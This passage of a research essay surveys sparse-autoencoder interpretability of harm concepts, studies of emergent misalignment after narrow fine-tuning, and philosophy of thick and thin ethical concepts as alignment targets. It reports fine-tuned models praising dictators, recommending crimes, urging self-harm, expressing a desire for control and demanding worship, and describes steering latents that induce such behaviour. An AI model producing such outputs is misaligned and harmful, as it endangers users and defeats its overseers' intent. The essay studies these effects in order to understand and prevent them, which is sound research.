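where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The full loss also has a term to revive unused latents, and a limit on active latents takes the place of a sparsity penalty.

Suppose the harm latent is among the first 2,048 and the poisoning latent comes later. On a poisoning text, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct h + p without the poisoning latent. The squared error is 2 if the harm latent doesn't fire and 1 if it fires at strength 1. Training therefore favors a harm latent that fires on poisoning, and the later latent only has to add p.

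For a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", because that name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female names still fired on "Lily" too.

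On the first-letter test in Gemma 2 2B, nesting cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 when about 40 latents were active per token. It cut the number of main latents per letter from three to one. The Matryoshka SAE was also better at removing one concept without affecting others. But it explained 70 percent of the variance in the activations instead of 72 percent, and training took about 50 percent longer.

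Those drawbacks are small for such a large improvement. Smith and colleagues called Matryoshka SAEs an optimistic sign but did not report trying one on harmful intent.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) instead breaks up patterns of words that appear together in the training text. This reduced absorption in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160m, and it narrowed the gap to ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. The paper suggests that absorption and poor performance on new data both come from training objectives that allow shortcuts. That would fit the DeepMind results, but the two faults could also be unrelated, since one change to the training can correct both.

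### Feature hedging

Nesting worsens a different error, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. It affects any dictionary too small to give each concept its own latent. For example, if the smallest dictionary of a Matryoshka SAE has a harm latent but no poisoning latent, the harm latent has to reconstruct poisoning texts alone. It does this slightly better if its direction includes some poisoning.

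The amount can be calculated for a single latent. Let r again be the share of texts that involve only other harms and q the share that involve poisoning. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the direction with the smallest average error lies at an angle θ from h, towards p, where

tan 2θ = 2q / r

If other harms appear in 20 percent of texts and poisoning in 5 percent, θ is about 13 degrees, and the latent contains about a quarter as much poisoning as harm. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained a one-latent SAE on features with these frequencies and got the same ratio. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help, because a harm latent with some poisoning mixed in fires no more often than a pure one.

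Hedging can also occur between features that aren't parent and child. If two features tend to appear together, a latent for one can include some of the other, and if they tend not to, it can include a negative amount. A "fraud" latent in a small dictionary might therefore partly represent the absence of violence.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in a "harm" latent | Does not fire on poisoning | Has some poisoning mixed in |
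| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for accurate reconstruction |
| Gets worse with | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |
| Arises between | Parent and child concepts | Any correlated concepts |

To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose some of what the new latents represent. The researchers therefore measured how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would produce. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell steeply as SAEs grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero. In one case, the new latent represented links to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that changed most represented "rel", a piece of HTML code used mainly for such links.

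Using a smaller dictionary to avoid gaps in a harm latent would therefore make the latent pick up parts of other concepts. But absorption subtracts some of the poisoning feature from the latent's encoder weights and hedging adds some, so the two errors could cancel out in the right mixture. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried this by giving the smaller dictionaries in a Matryoshka SAE less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly.

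In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers gave each dictionary in a Matryoshka SAE about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. This version did better than a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on several tests, including finding a concept with few latents, and absorption stayed low. But heavier weights on the small dictionaries worked better on a test of removing misleading cues from a classifier, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

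They also show that a single weight can't always cancel both errors for every feature. By the formula above, the amount of hedging depends on how often the child appears compared with the rest of the parent. If fraud is more common than poisoning in the training text, a weight that removes the right amount of poisoning from the harm latent could still leave too much fraud in it.

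## Whether narrow training moves one broad feature

A gap in what a sparse autoencoder's latent fires on can make a broad feature look narrow, so evidence that doesn't depend on latents is useful. Fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) can provide it. If training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave worse everywhere, something broad has probably changed inside it. This is the strongest causal argument for the unified view.

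### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. When users then asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised dictators, recommended crimes or told them to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 percent of the answers to 48 preregistered questions.

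If the strict fragmented view is right, this shouldn't happen. Training on insecure code would strengthen the narrow features that produce insecure code but would not change the model's advice about money or marriage.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which users requested the same insecure code for a security course. Training on this version mostly did not produce the broad effect, so learning to write insecure code was not enough to cause it. But when Nadaf repeated the comparison on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the educational version led to slightly more misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0 percent) than the ordinary one (1.8 to 5.2 percent). Nadaf also cites a replication attempt in which emergent misalignment appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models.

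### Broad but uneven changes

If narrow training moved a single broad feature, different kinds of misbehaviour should increase together. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 104 fine-tuned models, made by training eight models on each of 13 datasets. It measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data.

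One component accounted for 77.5 percent of the variance in how the eight behaviours changed, and all eight increased along it. The next component, with 9.8 percent, was mostly deception, and the third, with 4.1 percent, was mostly weapons. If pᵢ is each component's share, the effective number of dimensions is

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₈²) = 1.63

When the researchers shuffled the behaviour labels, it was 7.38.

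The large first component is weaker evidence for a single broad feature than it appears, because the researchers had first subtracted each dataset's average, so the remaining variation was between models. Some models change far more than others under any fine-tuning. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible), the average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. A model that changes easily will score high on all eight behaviours, which would produce a large first component even if the behaviours had separate causes.

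The profiles also varied among models that looked equally misaligned. Of 1,317 pairs of models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) similarly found that misalignment varied between questions, and that they could predict some of the variation from the model's activations before fine-tuning.

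### The toxic persona and its neighbours

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o. They reproduced the insecure-code result and got the same effect from incorrect advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the model's middle layer and picked the 1,000 latents that became most active after fine-tuning. They steered the original model with each of these and found the ten that caused the most misalignment while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10 percent.

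The strongest latent was named "toxic persona." It fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding its direction made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The latent became more active in every misaligned model examined. It also became more active when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, a share too small to produce any misaligned answers.

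The other nine latents were mostly for sarcasm, satire and fiction, such as sarcastic advice, understatement and scathing reviews. Their directions were more similar to one another than those of random latents, but they had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts without reducing its accuracy, while steering with a satire latent made it less accurate. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, and those trained on incorrect advice more often gave harmful advice. None of them matched the profile of any single latent, so fine-tuning seems to have moved a mixture of related latents. The method also favoured latents that the models shared, because it ranked latents by their average increase across nine misaligned models.

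Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied a similar method to four open models. Of the 126 latents they selected, 25 caused misalignment. The strongest, a latent for harmful jailbreak personas in Gemma 3 27B, made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 9B, three latents each caused more misalignment than fine-tuning did, so a model can evidently have several latents that cause misalignment. One made the model say that everyone should worship it, another made it prescribe roles for men and women, and the third made it produce rhetoric about mobilising the masses.

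### A subspace found before training

Latents chosen because they changed during fine-tuning might be effects of misalignment rather than its cause. Nadaf therefore looked for the broad feature in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. The model generated a response under a neutral prompt, and Nadaf then ran that response back through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the response was identical both times, the difference in its activations had to come from the description of the speaker.

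Nadaf averaged this difference over each response, collected the averages for many pairs of prompts, and found the four directions that best accounted for them. These span a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activations. Nadaf did this separately for medicine, finance, sports and code. The overlap between two of these subspaces is

(cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

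where the θs are the angles between their best-matched directions. It is 1 for identical subspaces and about 4/5,120, or 0.0008, for random ones. The average across the four domains was 0.513.

High overlap alone doesn't show that the persona subspaces have anything to do with character. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more across domains, at 0.801, because a contrast such as formal versus casual is much the same in any subject. But the shared part of the persona subspaces overlapped only 0.182 with the shared part of the style subspaces.

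Nadaf then projected the persona subspace out of the activations throughout a fine-tune on bad advice, and separately added it to the original model.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning with the persona subspace projected out | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning with a random subspace projected out | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the original model | up to 45.4% |
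| Random vector added to the original model | none |

This is the best evidence that a broad feature exists before fine-tuning and that the training uses it. But projecting out the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour: its score for giving the bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to zero. The tests for narrow and broad misalignment used the same alignment ratings, so a general improvement would lower both scores. Nadaf acknowledges that the projection might have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions but may have been much less important to how the model works, so comparing against it doesn't rule out general damage.

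A related experiment suggests that the broad effect can be reduced without removing the narrow skill. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt projected out a persona direction during fine-tuning, which reduced broad misalignment from 4.75 to 1.6 percent while the model kept its narrow coding skill. Projecting out a random direction left misalignment at 4.4 percent.

The timing of the projection also matters. When Nadaf projected out the subspace only after fine-tuning, 36 percent of the misalignment disappeared. Either the trained model had other ways to express the misalignment, or the later projection was less effective.

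### A direction that made another model worse

If all emergent misalignment used the same feature, a direction found in one fine-tuned model should work in another. Soligo and colleagues made a similar claim in 2025. As Nadaf describes their results, the misalignment directions of models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Removing one model's direction from two others eliminated 90 and 78 percent of their misalignment. All the models started from the same checkpoint, and Soligo and colleagues warned that the underlying representation could still have several dimensions.

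Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of training data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They also rewrote some datasets in another format while keeping the content. For example, they turned a question about blood donation and its incorrect answer into a piece of code with the same mistake. One dataset contained unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on such tastes can also cause emergent misalignment.

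| Model | Training datasets | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The directions were similar when both datasets were conversational and much less similar when one was in code. Putting the same content in code instead of conversation also reduced misalignment by about half on average.

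Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.48 percent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model increased it to 15.28 percent. If the two models had used the same "bad" direction, both removals should have reduced the rate. The results include no comparison with removing a random direction, so it isn't clear whether the increase was specific to the insecure-code direction or whether removing many other directions would also have made the model worse.

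### Shared attention heads

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each model, they ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one moved the activations towards that model's misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Random rankings would produce fewer than 0.001 such heads on average (368 × (5/368)³).

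Replacing the top five heads' outputs with those of the original model reduced misalignment from 38.9 to 22.9 percent in the medical model, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the financial model and from 41.7 to 11.1 percent in the sports model. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers had much less effect. Outputs from the three shared heads also worked across models, with a donor model's outputs restoring, on average, 59 to 119 percent of the heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned answers.

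The tests used only nine prompts. All three datasets consisted of advice, so the results don't contradict Li and colleagues, who also found similar directions for medical and financial advice. Repeating the experiment with a model trained on insecure code would be more informative.

### Why the studies disagree

Differences in data format explain much of the conflict. The shared heads and the high cosines came from models trained on advice or other conversation, while the failures to transfer involved code. A direction for misaligned answers can also include their format. Suppose a vector's three entries represent bad character, advice and code, in that order. Two advice-trained models might both have the direction (1, 2, 0), and a code-trained model might have (1, 0, 2). The cosine is then 1 between the two advice models, but 0.2 between either of them and the code model. All three models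 share the bad character, but most of the similarity between the advice models comes from format.

Nadaf did find that the persona subspace for code overlapped with the others. But that subspace came from telling a model that hadn't been fine-tuned that the speaker was reckless, not from training the model on insecure code. Both results could be right if the model represents reckless speakers similarly in every subject and training on insecure code mostly changes something else.

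The choice of model probably matters too. Training GPT-4o on either insecure code or incorrect advice activated the toxic persona latent, although the insecure-code model had the most unusual mix of active latents. Nadaf's Qwen model barely became misaligned when trained on insecure code. The interventions also differed. Nadaf removed four dimensions throughout training, while Li and colleagues removed one direction after training, which may miss a feature that spans several.

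### A value or a character

The broad feature could be a value concept, such as harm, or a character who holds many values, such as a villain who is cruel, dishonest and power-hungry. Suppose a model represents these three traits along separate axes, and fictional villains usually have all of them. The direction from an ordinary speaker to a villain is then (1, 1, 1). Training that moves the model in this direction makes it crueller, more dishonest and more power-hungry, even if it has no single concept of "bad". Emergent misalignment is therefore compatible with fragmented values, as long as the model has learned which traits go together.

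The educational control fits either account. It changes both what the code implies about its author and whether anyone is harmed, since a student who asked for an example of insecure code is not a victim. The unpopular tastes are harder to explain with a concept of harm, because liking out-of-tune recorders hurts nobody, but they do suggest an odd speaker. The latents that Wang and colleagues found are also better evidence for characters, since sarcasm is a way of speaking rather than a value. Some of the reasoning models they trained to give bad answers also generated text describing themselves as having a "bad boy persona".

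Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained models on answers written in an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating character. The evil character caused far more misalignment than incorrect advice did, partly because its answers were openly malicious and the score measured malice. More interestingly, models trained to flatter people in one subject also flattered them in others, and models trained to make things up also did so in new subjects. If models learn characters, they can learn more than one bad one. Su and colleagues don't claim that character is the only hidden variable.

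Li and colleagues argue against the persona explanation. Their fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to questions whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In a smaller comparison, it averaged −0.75 after fine-tuning but only −0.08 when they prompted the model to be evil. The second average is misleading because the individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69. In Olmo, the prompted persona showed almost the same pattern as fine-tuning. A model that has only partly adopted a character might also express it more on questions that resemble its training.

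A better test would separate what a model recommends from how it judges other people. A villain can know that poisoning is cruel and still suggest it. If steering with the toxic persona direction made a model recommend poisoning but left its verdict on a poisoner unchanged, the direction would represent a character. If the model also stopped condemning the poisoner, either its value concept would have changed too or it would be judging as a villain would. The main experiments on emergent misalignment mostly score answers in the model's own voice, so they don't distinguish these cases.

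### Why one bad character does not imply one "good"

The best sign of a unified "good" is that emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers almost disappeared. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the model trained that way remained more likely to write insecure code. But GPT-4o had learned to be a helpful assistant before training on insecure code changed it. A small amount of good data may have brought back that character without strengthening a general concept of good.

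Moving away from a bad character doesn't necessarily make a model good either. In the example above, a flatterer who is dishonest but neither cruel nor hungry for power is (0, 1, 0). Projecting out the villain direction leaves (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), so two thirds of the dishonesty remains. Steering away from a bad character during training can even make a model worse. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt did this with a seven-billion-parameter model, and misalignment rose from about 24 to 51 percent. They suggest that training compensated for the steering by pushing the model harder toward the bad character.

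Vetter and colleagues found that good behaviour also involves several latents. Misaligned training suppressed latents for refusals, empathetic language, crisis response and the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening a single latent could undo most of the damage, but the kind of latent differed between models. In Llama trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a latent for claiming the role of an assistant reduced misalignment from 22.9 to 1.7 percent. In Gemma 2, strengthening one for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced it from 27.5 to 1.3 percent. These latents can make a model behave better without representing a complete idea of what is good, since an assistant can be polite and uncertain while helping someone do something terrible.

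Good characters can also disagree. One cautious doctor might withhold a frightening diagnosis to protect a patient, while another might insist on telling the truth. Both are very different from the reckless speaker in Nadaf's prompts, so an engineer can't use the contrast between reckless and cautious to choose between them.

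## Thin and thick ethical concepts as targets

Two good doctors can disagree about whether to tell a patient the truth. An engineer who cares which of them a model resembles may therefore have to target a concept rather than a character. The concept could be general, such as "good", or more specific, such as "honest" or "cruel". Philosophers have long argued about how these two kinds of concept are related, and the answer affects what the engineer would get by installing either one in a model.

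### Description and evaluation

Ethical concepts like good, bad, right and wrong are thin, meaning that someone who applies them to an act evaluates it but hardly describes it. Concepts like selfish, cruel and courageous are thick because they also describe. Someone who calls an act selfish, for example, evaluates it and describes the agent as putting herself first. The names come from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), which describes thick concepts as both world-guided and action-guiding. Whether someone is a coward, for example, depends on what he did, and people who have learned the word can agree about new cases. If the word applies, that often gives somebody a reason to act.

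Thickness and narrowness are different properties of a concept. "Unfair" is thick, yet it applies to exams, taxes and football matches, while "poisoning" is narrow but mostly descriptive. An engineer who divided "harm" into poisoning, theft and assault would therefore get narrower concepts, but not necessarily thick ones.

### Whether "cruel" comes apart

R. M. Hare had drawn a similar distinction in 1952, between words that are primarily and secondarily evaluative. As Williams explains Hare's account, a thick word has a descriptive part with a prescription attached. To call an act cruel is to say that it has a certain character and that one ought not to do acts of that character. If so, another word could pick out exactly the same acts without condemning them.

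John McDowell argued in 1981 that a thick ethical word may have no purely descriptive equivalent, an argument Pekka Väyrynen sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. Suppose an outsider tries to learn a close-knit community's word for some virtue without grasping why its members admire it. If the word were a description with approval attached, he could learn the description alone and apply the word to new cases as they do. McDowell thought he couldn't, because the acts might have nothing in common that he could recognise without understanding the evaluation. Cruel acts, for example, include beating a dog, mocking a stammer and giving someone false hope. It is hard to explain what connects them without using "cruel" or a word like it.

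Williams accepted this objection to Hare but added that an observer can learn to predict how a community uses a thick ethical word without sharing its values, as long as he can imagine its point of view. Similarly, a language model could apply "cruel" correctly and have no tendency to avoid cruelty.

Separabilists, who think that thick concepts divide into evaluation and description, reply that this doesn't require every thick word to have a neutral equivalent. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka (2009) analyse a courageous act roughly as one in which someone accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods greater than that harm, where this makes the act good. On this analysis the concept has separate evaluative and descriptive parts, but an outsider can't tell which acts qualify until he knows which goals count as good. This answers McDowell's argument, though it doesn't prove that thick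 concepts have this structure.

Simon Blackburn, another separabilist, thinks we need the division to criticise thick concepts. When people call adult women "cute", he says, they respond with admiration or envy to a childlike, unthreatening appearance. A critic wants to separate the admiration from the appearance and object to it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his opponents can make much the same criticism. They can accept that "cute" concerns that kind of appearance but deny that any such appearance in an adult deserves admiration.

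For editing a model, the number of parts in a thick concept matters less than whether the evaluation helps determine which acts the word covers. Hare thought it did not, while McDowell thought it did. Elstein and Hurka agree with McDowell on this point, although they agree with Hare that the evaluation can be separated from the description.

### "Chaste", "lewd" and where the evaluation comes from

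Most people on both sides assume that the evaluation is part of a thick word's meaning. Väyrynen doubts this, mainly because of objectionable thick concepts, whose associated values some people reject. Someone who sees nothing good in sexual restraint won't want to say "Isolde is chaste". She will also avoid "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?", although neither implies that Isolde is chaste. If the approval were part of what the first sentence asserts, negating that sentence or turning it into a question should remove the approval, but apparently the approval remains.

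Speakers can also set the evaluation aside, as when someone complains that a carnival was fun but not lewd and hopes it will be lewd next year. Väyrynen concludes that the evaluation is normally a background implication, which arises because everyone knows that people who use a thick term tend to accept certain values.

Brent Kyle defends the more common view. "Isn't chaste" tends to suggest "unchaste", and asking whether Isolde is chaste suggests that she might be. An objector therefore has reasons to avoid both sentences even if the approval is part of the meaning. Kyle needs two explanations and Väyrynen needs only one, but this isn't a decisive objection to Kyle's view. It also sounds wrong to say that taking the last piece of cake is selfish but not bad in any way. Willemsen and Reuter confirmed in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (2021) that people find such direct denials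 odd. Väyrynen's view allows for this, since it requires only that people can set the evaluation aside in less direct ways.

Surveys also suggest that the evaluation is easier to cancel for positive words such as "friendly" than for negative ones such as "rude". But the same may be true of "good" and "bad", so the difference could come from social rules about criticising people. Either way, a model's direction for "kind" may not be the reverse of its direction for "cruel".

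If Väyrynen is right, a model could have a purely descriptive feature for "chaste" and represent the approval separately, depending on who is speaking. The engineer could then use the feature without adopting the sexual morality that usually goes with it. She would also have to supply the evaluation herself, even for "cruel", by making the model avoid cruelty.

### Measuring evaluation in ordinary text

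Philosophers usually pick out thick concepts by intuition. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023), in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, looked for a statistical method instead. They guessed that "truly" and "really" emphasise evaluation, because "truly honest" sounds more natural than "truly sunny". For each of 45 adjectives in a large collection of American English, they calculated the share of uses that followed "truly" and the share that followed "really". They scaled both rates to average 1 and took the mean of the two.

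| Kind of adjective | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Thin | good, awful | 2.31 |
| Thick, not moral | funny, ugly | 1.75 |
| Thick, moral | honest, cruel | 0.99 |
| Value-associated | sunny, homeless | 0.25 |
| Descriptive | narrow, yellow | 0.22 |

Value-associated words call up pleasant or unpleasant feelings, but people don't normally use them to approve or disapprove of anything. After the researchers excluded two outliers, a statistical model that used only this score separated the thin and thick adjectives from the rest with 90.7 percent accuracy, compared with 55.8 percent for always guessing the larger group. The word "very" showed no such pattern.

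One of the four mistakes was "cruel", a standard example of a thick concept. The method also misclassified most thin words as non-moral thick ones. The results are decent evidence for a boundary between evaluating and describing, at least in a small set of adjectives that the researchers chose partly by intuition. They give less support to a sharp boundary between thin and thick concepts. Samuel Scheffler argued in 1987 that there may not be one, since concepts such as fairness, autonomy and consent seem to lie in between.

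Reuter and colleagues also show why measuring sentiment is not enough to identify moral evaluation. In one widely used dictionary of sentiment scores, "sunny" and "honest" both score 0.76, and "mouldy" and "rude" both score −0.71. An engineer who finds a direction by contrasting positive with negative words might therefore have found one that represents pleasantness rather than moral value, and she could use pairs like these to check.

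### A vector test

If the simplest form of separabilism holds inside a model, "cruel", "unfair" and "dishonest" should each combine the same evaluative part with a different description. The philosophers were arguing about human concepts, so a result from a model wouldn't settle their dispute, but an engineer would learn from it what she can edit. Suppose the four entries of a vector stand for badness, causing pain, treating people unequally and stating falsehoods.

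| Thick concept | Neutral comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Cruel (1, 2, 0, 0) | Causing pain (0, 2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Unfair (1, 0, 2, 0) | Treating people unequally (0, 0, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Dishonest (1, 0, 0, 2) | Stating falsehoods (0, 0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |

The cosine between "cruel" and "unfair" is only 0.2, but each differs from its morally neutral counterpart in the same way. Thick concepts can therefore have low cosines and still share an evaluative part. An engineer could test for this part by contrasting a bully who hurts a child with a dentist who does, a scholarship for the dean's nephew with one for poor students, and a con artist with a novelist. If the concepts share an evaluative part, the three differences should point the same way. They should also match a direction found with thin words such as "wrong" more closely than they match the direction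 from "sunny" to "mouldy".

No one seems to have run this test on thick moral concepts. The closest result is the good–bad component that Kozlowski and Boutyline found across their scales. They followed psychologists who have found, since the 1950s, that people's ratings of words on many scales reduce largely to three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity. When Kozlowski and Boutyline placed 360 words on the model's 32 scales, three components accounted for over 70 percent of the variance.

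But their method makes a common evaluative part easier to find, because subtracting one opposite from the other removes any description they share. For example, "kind" and "cruel" both concern how someone treats others, so the subtraction removes that description and leaves the evaluation. The vector test also keeps the evaluation, but it subtracts a neutral act of the same type instead of an opposite.

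If the three differences pointed in unrelated directions, several explanations would be possible. The model might fuse evaluation and description, as McDowell's argument suggests people do. The comparisons might also be poor matches. A cruel person causes pain and is also indifferent to it or enjoys it, so the first difference would include that attitude as well as badness. Opponents of separability would expect this problem, because they doubt that a perfect neutral match exists. Elstein and Hurka could point out that in their analysis an act is good because of its other features, and adding vectors can't represent that relation. And if Väyrynen is right, the evaluation could depend on the sentence, so it might be present when a preacher calls a carnival lewd but not when a disappointed visitor says it wasn't lewd enough.

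Whatever the explanation, a failure would mean the engineer couldn't install "bad" once and rely on it to cover cruelty, unfairness and dishonesty. She would have to edit each concept separately and check which acts each one covered.

Passing the test would not show whether the evaluation helps the model decide which acts are cruel. To find out, she could project out the common part and ask the model to sort new cases. On Hare's account, the model should still sort them correctly but stop condemning the cruel ones. On McDowell's account, and on Elstein and Hurka's, it should start to make mistakes. Correct sorting could be misleading, though, if the model works like Williams's observer, because it might lose its own evaluation and still sort the cases by what it knows other people condemn.

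### Good deeds and good grammar

Even if a model has a single evaluative direction, that direction might not be specifically moral. People distinguish a good deed from a good sentence. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tests whether models do too. The study used 17 sentences about acts ranging from very immoral to very moral, with four versions of each containing increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

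In Qwen2.5-7B the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77, and that of a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages 9.29. Other models had the same fault, including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, but the closed commercial models did not. Across models, the size of the effect was unrelated to the number of parameters, which Cho and colleagues take as evidence that limited capacity is not the cause.

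In a second test, the sentences mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a nurse's watch, that was cheap in some versions and expensive in others. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings and at only 0.24 with the real prices. Some commercial models also mixed up the two. This test is less convincing than the one on grammar, because the models rated whole sentences, and a rating might reasonably include the value of a donated kidney as well as that of the watch.

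Moral content distorted Qwen's grammar ratings far more than grammar affected its moral ratings, which correlated at 0.97 with people's. Cho and colleagues report that they repaired the confusion by ablating the moral direction, in their case by reversing each activation's component along it. Strengthening that direction to make a model more moral might therefore make it worse at proofreading. Strengthening a direction derived from every use of the word "good" would also risk giving the model a preference for correct grammar and for expensive items such as watches.

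### "Good" or "cruel"

"Good" is an attractive target because it applies to acts that nobody thought to list. It may also work across languages. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compared English, Polish and French and found that the direction from negative to positive was largely shared, more so than the directions for arousal and dominance. But the study covered only three European languages, and it concerns positive and negative feeling in general. People can also share the concept of good while disagreeing about which acts are good.

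Hare made a related point about how far people can stretch a word. We would understand someone who called it good to torture enemies, though we would be appalled, but someone who called generous acts "selfish" would seem not to know the word. A thin concept like "good" always expresses approval, but people can apply it to very different acts. An engineer needs to specify the acts. If she makes "good" the model's target and the model's standards are wrong, it will pursue the wrong things and still correctly describe them as what it considers good.

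She would also have to choose among thin concepts. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to arrange 15 ethical concepts along three dimensions. Several sorted them into positive and negative, while others separated what is permissible from what is obligatory, or a person's character from justice. The models may not represent the concepts the way they describe them, but the distinction between permissible and obligatory matters in practice. Donating a kidney to a stranger is good but not obligatory. A model that aimed at "good" might press people to do it, while one that aimed only at meeting obligations would not.

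A thick concept such as "cruel" gives much more guidance than a thin one such as "good", and a researcher can check the model's use of it against cases on which people agree. But it covers few cases. Forging a tax return, for example, is wrong without being cruel. The evaluation that normally goes with a thick concept can also be mistaken. Rudeness is sometimes called for, and frugality is a fault in someone whose job is hospitality. A model that always avoided rudeness might fail to interrupt a caller who was talking a pensioner out of her savings.

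Thick concepts also reflect the outlook of the people who use them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that industriousness seems to count as a virtue only against a background such as the Protestant work ethic. A model trained on human writing will probably have learned "chaste" and "lewd" along with "cruel" and "honest", and an engineer can't determine from its activations which of these concepts should guide its behaviour. Scheffler's intermediate concepts may be better targets. "Fair" and "consent" rule out more than "good" does and depend less on one way of life than "chaste" does. People still disagree about them, for example over whether fair pay is equal or proportional.

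### Spelling out "good" with thick concepts

A compromise is to keep "good" as the target but specify it through many thick concepts, such as kind, honest, fair and not cruel. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues for a related approach, "thick models of value", which would give AI systems and institutions more structured representations of what people care about. It proposes grounding these representations in philosophical accounts of how people learn morally and come to endorse changes in their values. The proposal is about representing values in general and doesn't depend on finding directions in a model.

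The simplest way to build such a target inside a model would be to add up the directions for the thick concepts, reversing the sign for the bad ones. But a sum mostly keeps what its parts have in common. If ten directions overlapped as much as those for the moral foundations did in OLMo, their sum would have a cosine of about 0.88 with the shared part, so the target would be close to a thin concept. To avoid this, the engineer would have to score each concept separately and then apply a rule to the scores, such as rejecting any plan that scores high enough on cruelty, whatever its other scores.

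If the engineer uses separate scores, she has to decide how much each should count. "Cruel", "brutal" and "vicious" describe many of the same acts, so if each word counts once, a beating could get three points and a fraud only one, for being dishonest. She could correct this with weights, but to choose them she would have to judge how bad beatings and frauds are overall, which is a thin judgement. She would also need a thin judgement when thick concepts conflict, as honesty and kindness do for the two doctors.

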